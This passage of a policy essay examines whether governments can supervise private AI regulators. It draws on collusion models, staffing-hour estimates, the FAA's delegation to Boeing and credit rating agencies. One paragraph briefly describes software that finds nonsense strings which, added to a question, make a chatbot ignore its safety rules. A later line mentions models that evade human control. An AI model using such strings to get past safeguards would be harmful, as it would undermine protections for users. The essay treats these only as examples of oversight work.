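This arrangement fails when the worker and the engineer can trade secret favours. If the owner pays the engineer more for reporting fewer faults, the two can hide faults and share the extra money. A fixed wage doesn't solve the problem, because the worker can still reward the engineer for keeping quiet. The owner can't get honest information at any price, so he has no reason to hire the engineer.

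The owner can escape this trap if he has other evidence of the parts' quality and ties the engineer's pay to it. For example, he might pay less when customers complain. A government likewise needs independent evidence about AI models, because otherwise it can't tell an honest favorable report from one that a private regulator and its client arranged.

Tirole expects most secret favours to take forms other than cash, because cash is easier to use as evidence. Defence contractors, for example, gave jobs to officials who had dealt with them. A developer could hire a private regulator's staff or give the regulator other work. Tirole also argues that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, which is a reason to rotate supervisors. Rotation may help, but Gujarat's old limit of three consecutive years with the same factory did not stop auditors from reporting falsely.

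Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the theory to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. This is close to what a lax regulator does when it skips the difficult tests, and it leaves no damaging result to hide. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds that collusion adds no cost for the principal if the supervisor's report is "hard", or verifiable, information. A complete log of an AI test might come close to that standard, but the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release is much harder to verify.

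### What later models change

The published version of *Both eyes open* warns that auditing frontier AI "may no longer be sufficient" to protect society when there are few developers. When Bova reduces the number of developers in the model from 50 to about ten, their behaviour becomes more erratic and vigilant payments work less well. Reducing the number of auditors to ten makes no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors. Bova expects that including it would make a small auditing market perform worse.

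Bova also tries mixing the two kinds of payment. The market still works if bounties make up 10 percent of the total, but collapses at 20 percent. Governments could make bounties too large a share by accident, for example by rating auditors on how many unsafe developers they expose.

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) add the users of AI systems and reach a similar conclusion about expertise. If nobody can tell effective regulators from those that cut corners, regulators always do better by cutting corners, however harshly they could punish developers. Rewarding regulators for catching developers who break the rules produces some trustworthy development, as long as the AI system isn't too risky for users. But the reward again disappears once all developers comply. The more promising alternative is for users to avoid AI systems whose regulators have a bad reputation,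 though someone still has to find out which regulators cut corners.

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models two kinds of overseer in accounting, and its result is more encouraging for a government that can't guess where the problems are. An expert overseer gets a private hint about whether an audit has failed, then decides how thoroughly to check it. An overseer without expertise gets no hint but can commit in advance to a fixed level of checking. The expert does better only if the hints are informative enough, because a credible promise to check can deter carelessness by itself.

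This suggests that an AI supervisor could choose its back-checks at random and announce how many it will do, without knowing which regulators look suspicious. But the overseer in Gao and colleagues' model can always raise its chance of learning the truth by spending more, and it never blames a good auditor by mistake. An AI supervisor would still need competent testers to carry out each check, which is a larger part of the job than choosing whom to check.

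Governments may also decide that checking costs too much. Bova and colleagues assume that the government stays vigilant, but in *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), the government is one of the players and stops overseeing AI companies once oversight becomes expensive enough. A supervisor whose budget depends on yearly votes might behave similarly, especially after a few years without serious incidents.

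Even if a supervisor keeps its budget, its detection rate could fall as AI improves. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests for increasingly dangerous abilities. The chance of detecting that a model has passed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the combined sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. A 60 percent detection rate requires an R of about 0.92. If new models halve R, the rate falls to 37 percent.

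If the supervisor used the same tests to find what private regulators had missed, the smallest workable payment for vigilance would rise from about 1.7 to 2.7 times the profit gap. The supervisor could avoid this by updating its tests as often as the private regulators should update theirs, but that takes much the same knowledge of new models.

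## Whether a few regulators are easier to oversee than many developers

The main argument that supervision takes less expertise than direct regulation is that the government would have fewer organizations to oversee. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government that has to deal with 1,000 companies producing AI systems for some purpose. In a regulatory market, it would instead oversee "perhaps five or ten regulators", which would give it several sources of data and industry knowledge. Hadfield and Clark say that well-designed regulatory markets might make the government's job easier and cheaper, but they don't estimate by how much.

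### A rough count of the hours

A simple formula shows where the saving would come from. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Suppose there are n developers and a proper assessment of each takes h hours a year. Direct regulation then takes n·h hours. In a regulatory market with m private regulators, the supervisor spends a hours a year reviewing each regulator's staff, finances and methods, and also re-tests a share s of the developers. Supervision therefore takes

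m·a + s·n·h

hours. Here are two examples:

| | Many developers | Few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (n) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Hours to assess one developer (h) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Private regulators (m) | 8 | 3 |
| Hours to review one regulator (a) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of developers re-tested (s) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| **Hours for direct regulation** | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| **Hours for supervision** | 124,000 | 13,000 |

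With 1,000 developers, supervision takes about 6 percent as many hours as direct regulation. If each official works 1,600 hours a year, the government needs 78 officials instead of 1,250. With five developers, supervision takes 30 percent more hours than direct regulation, because the supervisor has to re-test more than 5 percent of them. Five percent of five developers is only a quarter of a developer.

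The number of regulators matters less than Hadfield and Clark's comparison suggests, because most of the saving comes from re-testing only a small sample of developers. In the first example, the supervisor spends 24,000 hours reviewing the eight regulators and 100,000 hours re-testing developers. Doubling the number of regulators would raise the total only to 148,000 hours, but re-testing 40 percent of the developers would raise it to 824,000.

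A 5 percent sample may be too small, because it allows 50 re-tests a year, or about six for each regulator. If a regulator wrongly passed 29 percent of its clients, the rate of false readings among Gujarat's pollution auditors, six re-tests would have nearly a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one wrong pass. If it wrongly passed 5 percent, the chance would be about 25 percent.

A government could also sample developers without creating a regulatory market. It could assess 50 at random each year, as tax authorities do with tax returns, and spend 100,000 hours, but nobody would assess the other 950 that year. In a regulatory market, private regulators assess all of them and the developers pay. The total work rises slightly, to 2,124,000 hours, but the government does only 124,000 of them. This is an advantage for a government that is short of staff, as long as the private regulators do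 the work properly.

### The few companies at the frontier

The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire an IVO would apply to very few companies. According to the summary of the July text from Rep. Trahan's office, it covers only developers of frontier models with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on security and evaluation as well as on training. A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, quotes Rep. Scott Franklin as saying that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

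The bill doesn't name these companies, but there are probably five to ten. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

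If the other numbers in the second example stay the same, supervision takes fewer hours than direct regulation once there are eight developers. With ten developers, supervision takes 17,000 hours and direct regulation takes 20,000. The two totals are therefore close for any plausible number of frontier developers, and a small change in the assumptions could change which is lower.

The most important assumption is how long it takes to review a private regulator compared with assessing a developer. With five developers, supervision requires three reviews of regulators and two re-tests, each as long as a full assessment, while direct regulation requires five assessments. Supervision therefore saves time only if a review takes less time than an assessment. The example assumes that a review takes longer, but 2,000 hours may be far too little to assess a company that releases several frontier models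 a year. If a good assessment took 20,000 hours and a review still took 3,000, supervision would take 49,000 hours and direct regulation 100,000.

That saving depends on re-testing only two of the five developers, so the supervisor may miss one that was wrongly passed. If it re-tested all five, it would do everything a direct regulator does and also review the private regulators.

Khan suggests that with roughly five laboratories to cover, a government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent" than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, takes this approach. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on IVOs instead.

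Khan points out that requiring a government agency to clear each frontier model before release works only as well as the agency can keep up. An understaffed agency would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely tested. Private regulators could probably expand faster, since developers pay for the work.

Having few developers also weakens competition among private regulators. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies can hardly support a competitive market, because each private regulator needs several clients that it could lose. Five developers aren't many more. A single private regulator would take the least time to supervise (7,000 hours in the second example), but developers would have nobody to switch to, and the government would find it hard to revoke its licence without leaving every developer unassessed. Even with three, closing one might leave the other two with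 more work than they could handle. A supervisor might then keep a poor private regulator in business because there was no good replacement.

Some of the supervisor's work doesn't shrink when there are few companies to oversee. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists duties such as defining when a change to a model is substantial, reviewing the bill's coverage thresholds and setting up confidential channels for incident reports. A direct regulator would have many of the same duties, but it wouldn't have to license anyone.

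### The many companies that use AI

Hadfield and Clark want regulatory markets to cover companies that use AI or build it into their products, as well as those that develop it. These could include banks, hospitals and employers, so 1,000 companies may be a low estimate. On numbers alone, the case for supervising a few regulators instead of every company is much stronger for this wider group than for frontier developers.

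Harms are often easier to measure here too. For example, a supervisor can compare how accurately a facial recognition system identifies different groups of people. The argument that a few regulators are easier to oversee is therefore strongest where the supervisor needs to know least about frontier AI, and weakest for risks such as bioweapons, where it needs to know most.

But a supervisor of many industries would need a wider range of knowledge. Suppose the 1,000 companies belong to ten industries, each with eight specialised regulators. Reviewing 80 regulators would take 240,000 hours, which brings the total to 340,000. That is still only 17 percent of the hours direct regulation would take. But the supervisor would need people who understand lending, medicine and eight other fields, because a team that is capable in one field can't simply move to the next.

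Competition among private regulators can also increase the knowledge a supervisor needs within a single industry. Hadfield and Clark imagine a market for regulating facial recognition in which three private regulators audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether test cases were fair. Each government decides which of the seven to license. A direct regulator could choose one method and learn to use it well, but a supervisor has to judge all three. If the market produces the new methods Hadfield and Clark hope for, the supervisor will have to learn those as well.

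### Fewer experts, but not less skilled ones

Because the formula treats all hours alike, it can show that a government needs fewer experts, but not that those experts can have less expertise.

In the first example, the supervisor employs the equivalent of 15 people to review private regulators and about 63 to re-test developers. Many of the 15 could be ordinary auditors, since much of the review concerns finances, records and independence. The 63 do the same work as the private regulators' testers, so they need to be about as skilled.

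The supervisor's average employee may even need to be more skilled than a direct regulator's. An agency with 1,250 staff can have a few senior people design tests and let junior staff run most of them. A supervisor does less of this routine work, so its staff spend more of their time on new methods and on cases where two testers disagree, which are harder to hand to a beginner. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would also set minimum technical qualifications for IVOs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. To set them, the department would need someone who knows what makes a tester competent.

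More staff can make up for a lack of time, but not for a lack of skill. If nobody in the agency knows the technique used in an attack on a model, ten mediocre testers will probably miss it just as one would. Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. If only two people in the agency understand how a model could help someone make a toxin, and one leaves, the agency loses half its capacity in that field.

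Still, needing fewer experts can make it easier to hire good ones. Suppose a government has to pay $500,000 a year, including overheads, to compete with AI companies for a tester. Paying 1,250 people that much costs $625 million a year, while paying 78 costs $39 million. A legislature might accept the second figure and reject the first. This is perhaps the best reply to worries about recruitment, though it depends on whether the government is willing to pay a few specialists much more than other officials. It also doesn't apply when there are only five developers, because supervision then needs about eight people and direct regulation about six.

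### When checking is easier than doing

Supporters of supervision could reply that a supervisor doesn't need the skill of the people it checks, because checking is easier than doing. Checking is clearly easier in some cases. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 work.

Some work on AI models is similar. Hadfield and Clark mention software that searches for strings of apparently meaningless characters that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules when added to a question. Developing such software takes research, but checking one of its results can take a minute. An official enters the question with the string attached and sees whether the chatbot answers. If the answer is supposed to be a recipe for a toxin, the official also needs a biologist to say whether the recipe would work, but the biologist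 doesn't have to know how the software found the string.

An official can also rerun a fixed set of questions, or use a digital fingerprint of the model's files to confirm that the private regulator tested the version the developer released. These checks need some technical staff, but few of them have to be leading researchers. The checks work because the private regulator hands over something the official can test, such as a string, a score or a file.

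The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to check. Failed attacks can't prove it, because a better tester might have succeeded. To judge whether the testers searched well enough, the supervisor has to know which techniques are current, how long a determined attacker would try, and whether the testers used tools that attackers could get. The supervisor would need most of the same knowledge to do the testing itself.

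Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons target depends on a claim of this kind. Private regulators with an incentive to please their clients will tend to report too little danger rather than too much. A lax regulator will say it found nothing, and that kind of report is the hardest to check. The supervisor can usually confirm a report of a dangerous result quickly, but it also has less reason to doubt one.

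Some claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are easy to check. A model that can't answer basic biology questions, for example, is unlikely to guide anyone through making a toxin. Such claims become harder to judge as a model gets closer to having the ability. The FRONTIER Act's requirement covers frontier models, which are closer than older ones.

A private regulator could make its work easier to check by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones. Suppose biologists agree that making a certain toxin involves one especially difficult step that an amateur would fail without help. The private regulator could then concentrate on whether the model gives useful help with that step, and the supervisor would have one narrow claim to examine instead of a general assurance about the whole process. But the supervisor would still be checking a negative claim, that the model does not give useful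 help, and the biologists would have to be right that no easier route exists.

### Competition for the same specialists

The argument about salaries is more favourable to regulatory markets. Private regulators can charge fees and raise money from investors, so they can pay market salaries, which governments struggle to do. A tester who would never take a government job might still work on oversight.

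But private regulators won't necessarily pay that well. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, developers choose among them on cost and efficiency, which could push fees below the cost of a proper assessment, as happened with Gujarat's pollution audits. A supervisor can prevent this only if it notices when a private regulator charges too little to do the job properly.

The supervisor also needs people from the same pool. A footnote in Hadfield and Clark's article shows how small that pool can be. Beth Barnes founded METR, an evaluation nonprofit that grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Both had worked for the developer OpenAI before leading these independent organisations, which might apply for a licence. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

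Another note describes Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024. A government that wanted the same specialists would be bidding against a very large company. Hadfield and Clark also cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2 percent of AI research concerns safety. This suggests that the supply of people with relevant experience is limited, though it isn't a count of testers.

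Under the formula, re-testing adds proportionally more work when there are few developers. In the second example, the private regulators spend 10,000 hours testing and the supervisor spends 4,000 re-testing, so the scheme needs 40 percent more testing than direct regulation. The supervisor would also need testers for some of the 9,000 hours it spends reviewing private regulators. With 1,000 developers, re-testing adds only 5 percent.

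The White House agreement could soon increase this competition, because six large companies now want external auditors by the same date. Anyone they hire will probably be unavailable to a government supervisor for a while, whether or not Congress passes one of the bills.

Governments can attract specialists with more than pay, as the UK's AI Security Institute has shown by recruiting from leading AI companies. They can offer public service and, for some staff, access to classified information. People may also move from private regulators into government, where they would know which shortcuts to look for.

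If the market made oversight a well-paid career, more biologists and programmers might train for it, and a supervisor could later recruit some of them. But new testers take time to gain experience, and the supervisor needs experienced staff at the start, when it has to decide who gets the first licences.

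## How a supervisor loses the knowledge it delegates

Even a government that hires experienced testers in time to grant the first licences may not keep their knowledge for long. Apart from doing back-checks, its officials would mostly read private regulators' reports, which contain only what the regulators' own testers chose to write down.

People who test AI models learn new attacks by trying them. An official who stops testing may remember the best attacks of two years ago without knowing which of them still work. The most skilled officials also have a reason to leave for a private regulator or a developer, where they can test models again and earn more. Their replacements have never tested models, so they ask the private regulators how it works, and the supervisor ends up learning about the risks mainly from the companies it should be checking.

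This can happen without any cut in staff. Suppose a supervisor starts with 20 experienced testers, loses 15 percent of its staff every year and replaces everyone who leaves with a beginner who needs three years of practice. If the office still tests models, it will settle at about 12 experienced people. If it only reads reports, so beginners never get that practice, it will have about 9 experienced people after five years and 4 after ten, even though its headcount is still 20. The second case is a little too pessimistic, since people can learn something from courses and reading. Back-checks should slow the decline because officials have to do some testing themselves, much as the inspectors of American audit firms have to work through real audits.

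### Boeing's delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. Under its older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, usually for a year at a time, and gave each an FAA adviser with similar expertise. If the adviser was unhappy with an engineer's work, the FAA could let the appointment expire.

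In 2005 the FAA created a programme that gave this authority to companies instead of individuals. Under it, Boeing chose and managed its own delegates, and the FAA oversaw Boeing's procedures. The FAA expected the change to free its staff for tasks more critical to safety. The union representing FAA engineers warned that oversight would become less technical, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

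The older system had faults too. Clark and Hadfield cite an analysis of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008 that found 45 cases in which the agency had missed failures in the certification of safety systems. But delegation then went much further. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also by Democratic staff, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and that Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft.

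In 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for about 1,500 delegates. If each engineer spent 1,600 hours a year on oversight alone, each delegate would get about 26 hours of attention, but the engineers also had their own certification work. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, found that FAA staff who oversaw delegates often reported minor problems such as paperwork errors. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did manufacturing work on the FAA's behalf, and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

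The Boeing office also lacked the right specialists. According to an account quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, the Seattle office that had previously overseen the company had many flight-control specialists, including senior engineers, while the Boeing office had two for all of the company's programmes. Both had very limited experience, and neither had training in the 737's systems. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the office had no dedicated specialist in human factors, the study of how people such as pilots respond to machines. The inspector general later reported that the office had lost valuable knowledge because of high turnover.

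An international panel that reviewed the certification found some evidence that the FAA had let experienced staff lose their skills. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, the panel thought FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the aircraft "due to lack of involvement". Hiring junior staff is a separate problem, and turnover doesn't show that the engineers left for Boeing.

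The FAA even treated its own reduced involvement as a measure of success. From 2016 it used a scorecard, developed with industry, to track how well delegation was working. One goal was for the FAA to find a smaller share of known breaches each year and the companies a larger share. The score could improve because companies reported their own mistakes more honestly, but it would also improve if FAA staff looked less carefully.

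### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. It originally kept the software's safety documents for its own engineers to review, but later delegated that review to Boeing as well. A 2021 audit by DOT's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

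Boeing's delegates had kept important facts from the FAA. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that in 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating, after a test pilot had trouble with this in flight. Boeing reviewed the concern and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA. Several delegates also knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, which the pilot considered catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA either, and no rule specifically required them to.

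This makes secrecy look like the cause of the failure, rather than a lack of expertise. The international panel thought that if FAA technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was shocked to discover that such a critical function relied on a single sensor, and that other engineers would have noticed the flaw too. These judgements are easier to make after two crashes, but they suggest the FAA employed people who could have recognised the danger.

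The effects of secrecy and a lack of expertise are hard to separate, though. Someone who understands flight controls knows to ask how many sensors the software uses, how far it can move the tail surfaces and how quickly a pilot has to react. An office with two inexperienced specialists was less likely to ask these questions or notice an evasive answer.

It is also uncertain how much a closer review would have achieved. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether the 737 MAX would have been safer if the FAA had certified it as a new aircraft instead of a new version of the 737. All said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certification would have required Boeing to meet more modern safety rules.

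### When managers overruled their specialists

In some of its failures, the FAA had the expertise it needed but didn't act on it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts on a rudder cable in Boeing's 737 MAX and on lightning protection in its 787. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, described a similar case to the Senate committee. An FAA specialist had warned that the 787's lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure, but the FAA certified the aircraft without one. After battery fires led the FAA to ground the 787 in 2013, Boeing had to add a containment box much like the one the specialist had proposed.

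In a survey the FAA commissioned in 2019, 56 percent of respondents from its aircraft certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The remark could be about a lack of technical knowledge, support from managers, or both.

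The best evidence for delegation is how safe flying had become. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had a single passenger death, even as manufacturers did more of the certification work. But the same record made it hard to notice that the FAA was losing skill, because crashes are so rare that an office can lose its specialists years before an accident reveals the problem. The House committee's staff thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

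### The reform law and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law partly restores the older system by requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates and give them FAA advisers. It also bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress repealed a separate provision that would have let manufacturers certify their own designs.

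The law also required the FAA to review whether it had enough technical staff, but the FAA missed the September 2021 deadline. A month later, its Boeing office had 31 engineers and technical project managers, which the Senate Commerce Committee described as a small increase.

Conditions for Boeing's delegates were slow to improve. An expert panel later found that the more than 1,000 staff responsible for day-to-day safety oversight were unclear about their roles and feared repercussions for raising concerns, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*.

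On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA sent about 35 people to audit Boeing and a major supplier for six weeks, with about 48 hours' notice. The auditors alleged 97 breaches by Boeing, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Inspectors were already supposed to audit the 737 factory at least 18 times a year, but the FAA typically gave Boeing one or two weeks' notice of those audits.

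The special audit suggests that FAA staff could find problems in a factory when the agency sent enough of them and gave little warning. They seem to have known about many of the problems beforehand. A retired manager of the FAA's Boeing office told accident investigators that "you could walk into any facility and have findings". The FAA had apparently lacked the staff or the will to get the problems fixed, more than the expertise to see them. But the audit is little help in judging whether the FAA had become better at assessing something like MCAS, because noticing that a mechanic lacks the right tool takes far less specialised knowledge.

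The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that those processes were not effective. In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of factory workers, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless returned some authority to Boeing. The agency had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Boeing's delegates could now issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This should at least keep the inspectors in practice and let the FAA compare their results with those of the delegates.

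### Employees and independent firms

Unlike private regulators, Boeing's delegates worked for the company whose aircraft they were judging. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure". Clark and Hadfield argued in 2019 that an independent start-up, overseen by the FAA, would not have faced the same conflict. Its staff could have tested MCAS, and how well typical pilots coped with it, without disobeying their managers.

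Independence would probably have helped, though one of Europe's notified bodies was independent and still missed the PIP breast-implant fraud. An outside firm would still have wanted Boeing's business, and hiring one would not have given the FAA more flight-control specialists.

An AI supervisor might lose touch with technical work even faster than the FAA did, because private regulators would write their own technical requirements, while Boeing's delegates checked aircraft against detailed rules that the FAA had written. But a supervisor with several private regulators could compare their work and replace a bad one more easily than the FAA could replace Boeing's delegates.

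### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for private regulators because they are independent of the companies they judge. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and American authorities have given these estimates official force. From the 1930s, for example, regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies rated "speculative". In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from a few agencies it recognised in setting how much capital brokers had to hold. Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds soon referred to ratings too.

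Clark and Hadfield explain that in the same decade, the agencies stopped charging investors for ratings and began charging borrowers. A borrower often needed a good rating before banks or pension funds could buy its debt, and it could switch to a more generous agency.

The rules also let officials judge a bond by its rating without knowing how to value the mortgages behind it. It isn't clear that the regulators had ever been good at this, so they may not have lost any skill, but the rules gave them little reason to develop it.

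Credit ratings showed early signs of being unreliable. Orange County in California received the highest rating for a bond issue a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Enron had high ratings until just before its bankruptcy in 2001. In the 2008 crisis, the agencies abruptly downgraded entire classes of mortgage securities from AAA, the top rating, to junk.

Until 2006 the SEC had no formal system for overseeing the rating agencies, and it had shielded them from lawsuits by people who relied on their ratings. That year Congress let the SEC register agencies, demand information from them and suspend any that lacked the resources to produce sound ratings. But it also prohibited the SEC from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. The SEC most clearly lacked authority, because even if it had employed mortgage experts who spotted a bad method in 2007,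 it could not have ordered an agency to change it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC. The office must examine every recognised agency at least once a year (there were ten when Clark and Hadfield wrote), and its staff must include experts in corporate, municipal and structured debt. But it can't bring enforcement cases by itself. It publishes only a summary of its findings and doesn't name the agencies that broke the rules, so outsiders struggle to judge either the agencies or the examiners.

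The ban on regulating methods also survived, and it limits what the SEC can punish. In 2015 the SEC suspended Standard & Poor's (S&P) from rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year, after finding that S&P had misled investors about how it calculated its ratings. In 2024 the SEC fined six rating agencies a total of more than $49 million for failing to preserve their employees' electronic messages. Neither case required the SEC to show that a rating method was unsound.

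Removing a large agency would be harder still. Clark and Hadfield doubt that any threat to withdraw an agency's recognition would be credible, because Moody's and S&P dominate the market and so many financial rules and contracts depend on ratings. Hiring more analysts would not solve that problem. A supervisor of AI regulators could face a similar one if insurers, customers and courts came to rely on certificates from one or two firms.

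### Underinvestment or a returning expertise gap

Hadfield and Clark use both cases as warnings that governments may fail to invest in oversight. They describe the FAA's oversight of Boeing as "grossly underfunded and inadequate", and blame the rating agencies' failure on the agencies' protection from liability and the lack of formal oversight. They add that in a regulatory market, developers' fees would cover some of the cost of regulation, so regulation would depend less on government budgets. But those fees would pay the private regulators, whereas the FAA lacked government staff to oversee Boeing. Hadfield and Clark accept that government oversight would still need "robust funding".

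A critic of regulatory markets can read the same facts as a return of the expertise gap. The FAA relied more on manufacturers as aircraft became more complex, and it ended up with too few people who understood one of the most dangerous systems on a new aircraft. This explanation overlaps with a lack of money, since a bigger budget could have paid for senior flight-control engineers, but the two call for different fixes. Congress could solve most of a funding problem within a few years. But if the FAA's engineers lost touch because they no longer did the work, new recruits would eventually lose touch too, unless the FAA kept some of that work for itself.

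The critic's explanation fits MCAS better, because the FAA lacked both specialists and involvement. Underinvestment better explains the factory inspections, where a larger team quickly found dozens of problems. Neither explanation accounts for the managers who ignored their own specialists or the law that barred the SEC from regulating rating methods.

The FAA also had advantages that an AI supervisor would lack. It had decades of experience before it delegated so much to Boeing. The 737 MAX was also a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so an engineer who had learned the 737's systems in the 1990s would still have known a good deal about the MAX. Much less of what an official learned from testing an AI model two years ago would still apply.

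## What staff, money and powers the 2026 AI laws and bills give supervisors

The FAA had experienced engineers before it lost touch with Boeing's work. An American supervisor of IVOs would have to find its experts after the law passed, so it would depend heavily on the staff, money and powers that law provided. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of this difficulty because its July 2026 text lists the supervisor's duties in detail.

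### An office created in a definition

The July text introduces the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its list of definitions, in an entry that lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint someone to the post. Critics correctly complain that the bill does nothing else to set up an office. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes nine sections, none of which covers the Under Secretary's staff or budget. The department's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, but the Secretary could choose this one alone. That would be faster but would make the Under Secretary less independent.

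The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to write three sets of rules. The first would cover the licensing and oversight of IVOs, including conflicts of interest, applications and minimum requirements for assessments. The second would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the documents explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would also have to open two confidential reporting channels by the same deadline.

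That is very little time even for an experienced agency. The bill requires the ordinary federal procedure of publishing proposed rules and considering public comments before finalizing them. If the Secretary takes 60 days to find an Under Secretary and a few staff, and the public gets 60 days to comment, the office has 60 days left to draft three sets of proposals, read the comments and write the final versions. Developers and would-be IVOs would probably send the longest and most technical comments, and officials who had never tested a model would struggle to tell which objections were sound.

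Agencies often miss such deadlines, as the FAA did with the staffing review that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes. A delay would hold up the whole scheme. The largest developers must hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one with room for clients, but the bill sets no date for that first licence. If the office used all 180 days and then immediately licensed an IVO, developers would have until about 18 months after enactment. If it had too few staff to judge applications, the requirement might never take effect.

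### What would arrive each year

Once the scheme was running, every IVO would have to report on its client at least every six months, and the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its own report within 30 days. A wider group of developers must summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and submit a redacted copy of a yearly audit. This group covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

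Suppose six companies need an IVO and the wider group has ten companies, including those six. The office would receive 74 documents a year, not counting incident reports: 12 assessments, 12 replies, 40 risk summaries and 10 audits.

If a specialist spent 200 hours on each assessment and its supporting records, and 40 hours on each of the other documents, reading them all would take 4,880 hours, or about a year's work for three people. But three people would struggle to cover both biological weapons and cyberattacks, let alone models that evade human control. The estimate also leaves out licensing, rule-writing and re-testing.

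The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report and risk summary that developers submit. Its section on IVOs does not similarly require a review of the IVOs' assessments, which are the main evidence of whether an IVO is doing its job. If the Under Secretary's office were busy, it could leave those assessments unread until something went wrong.

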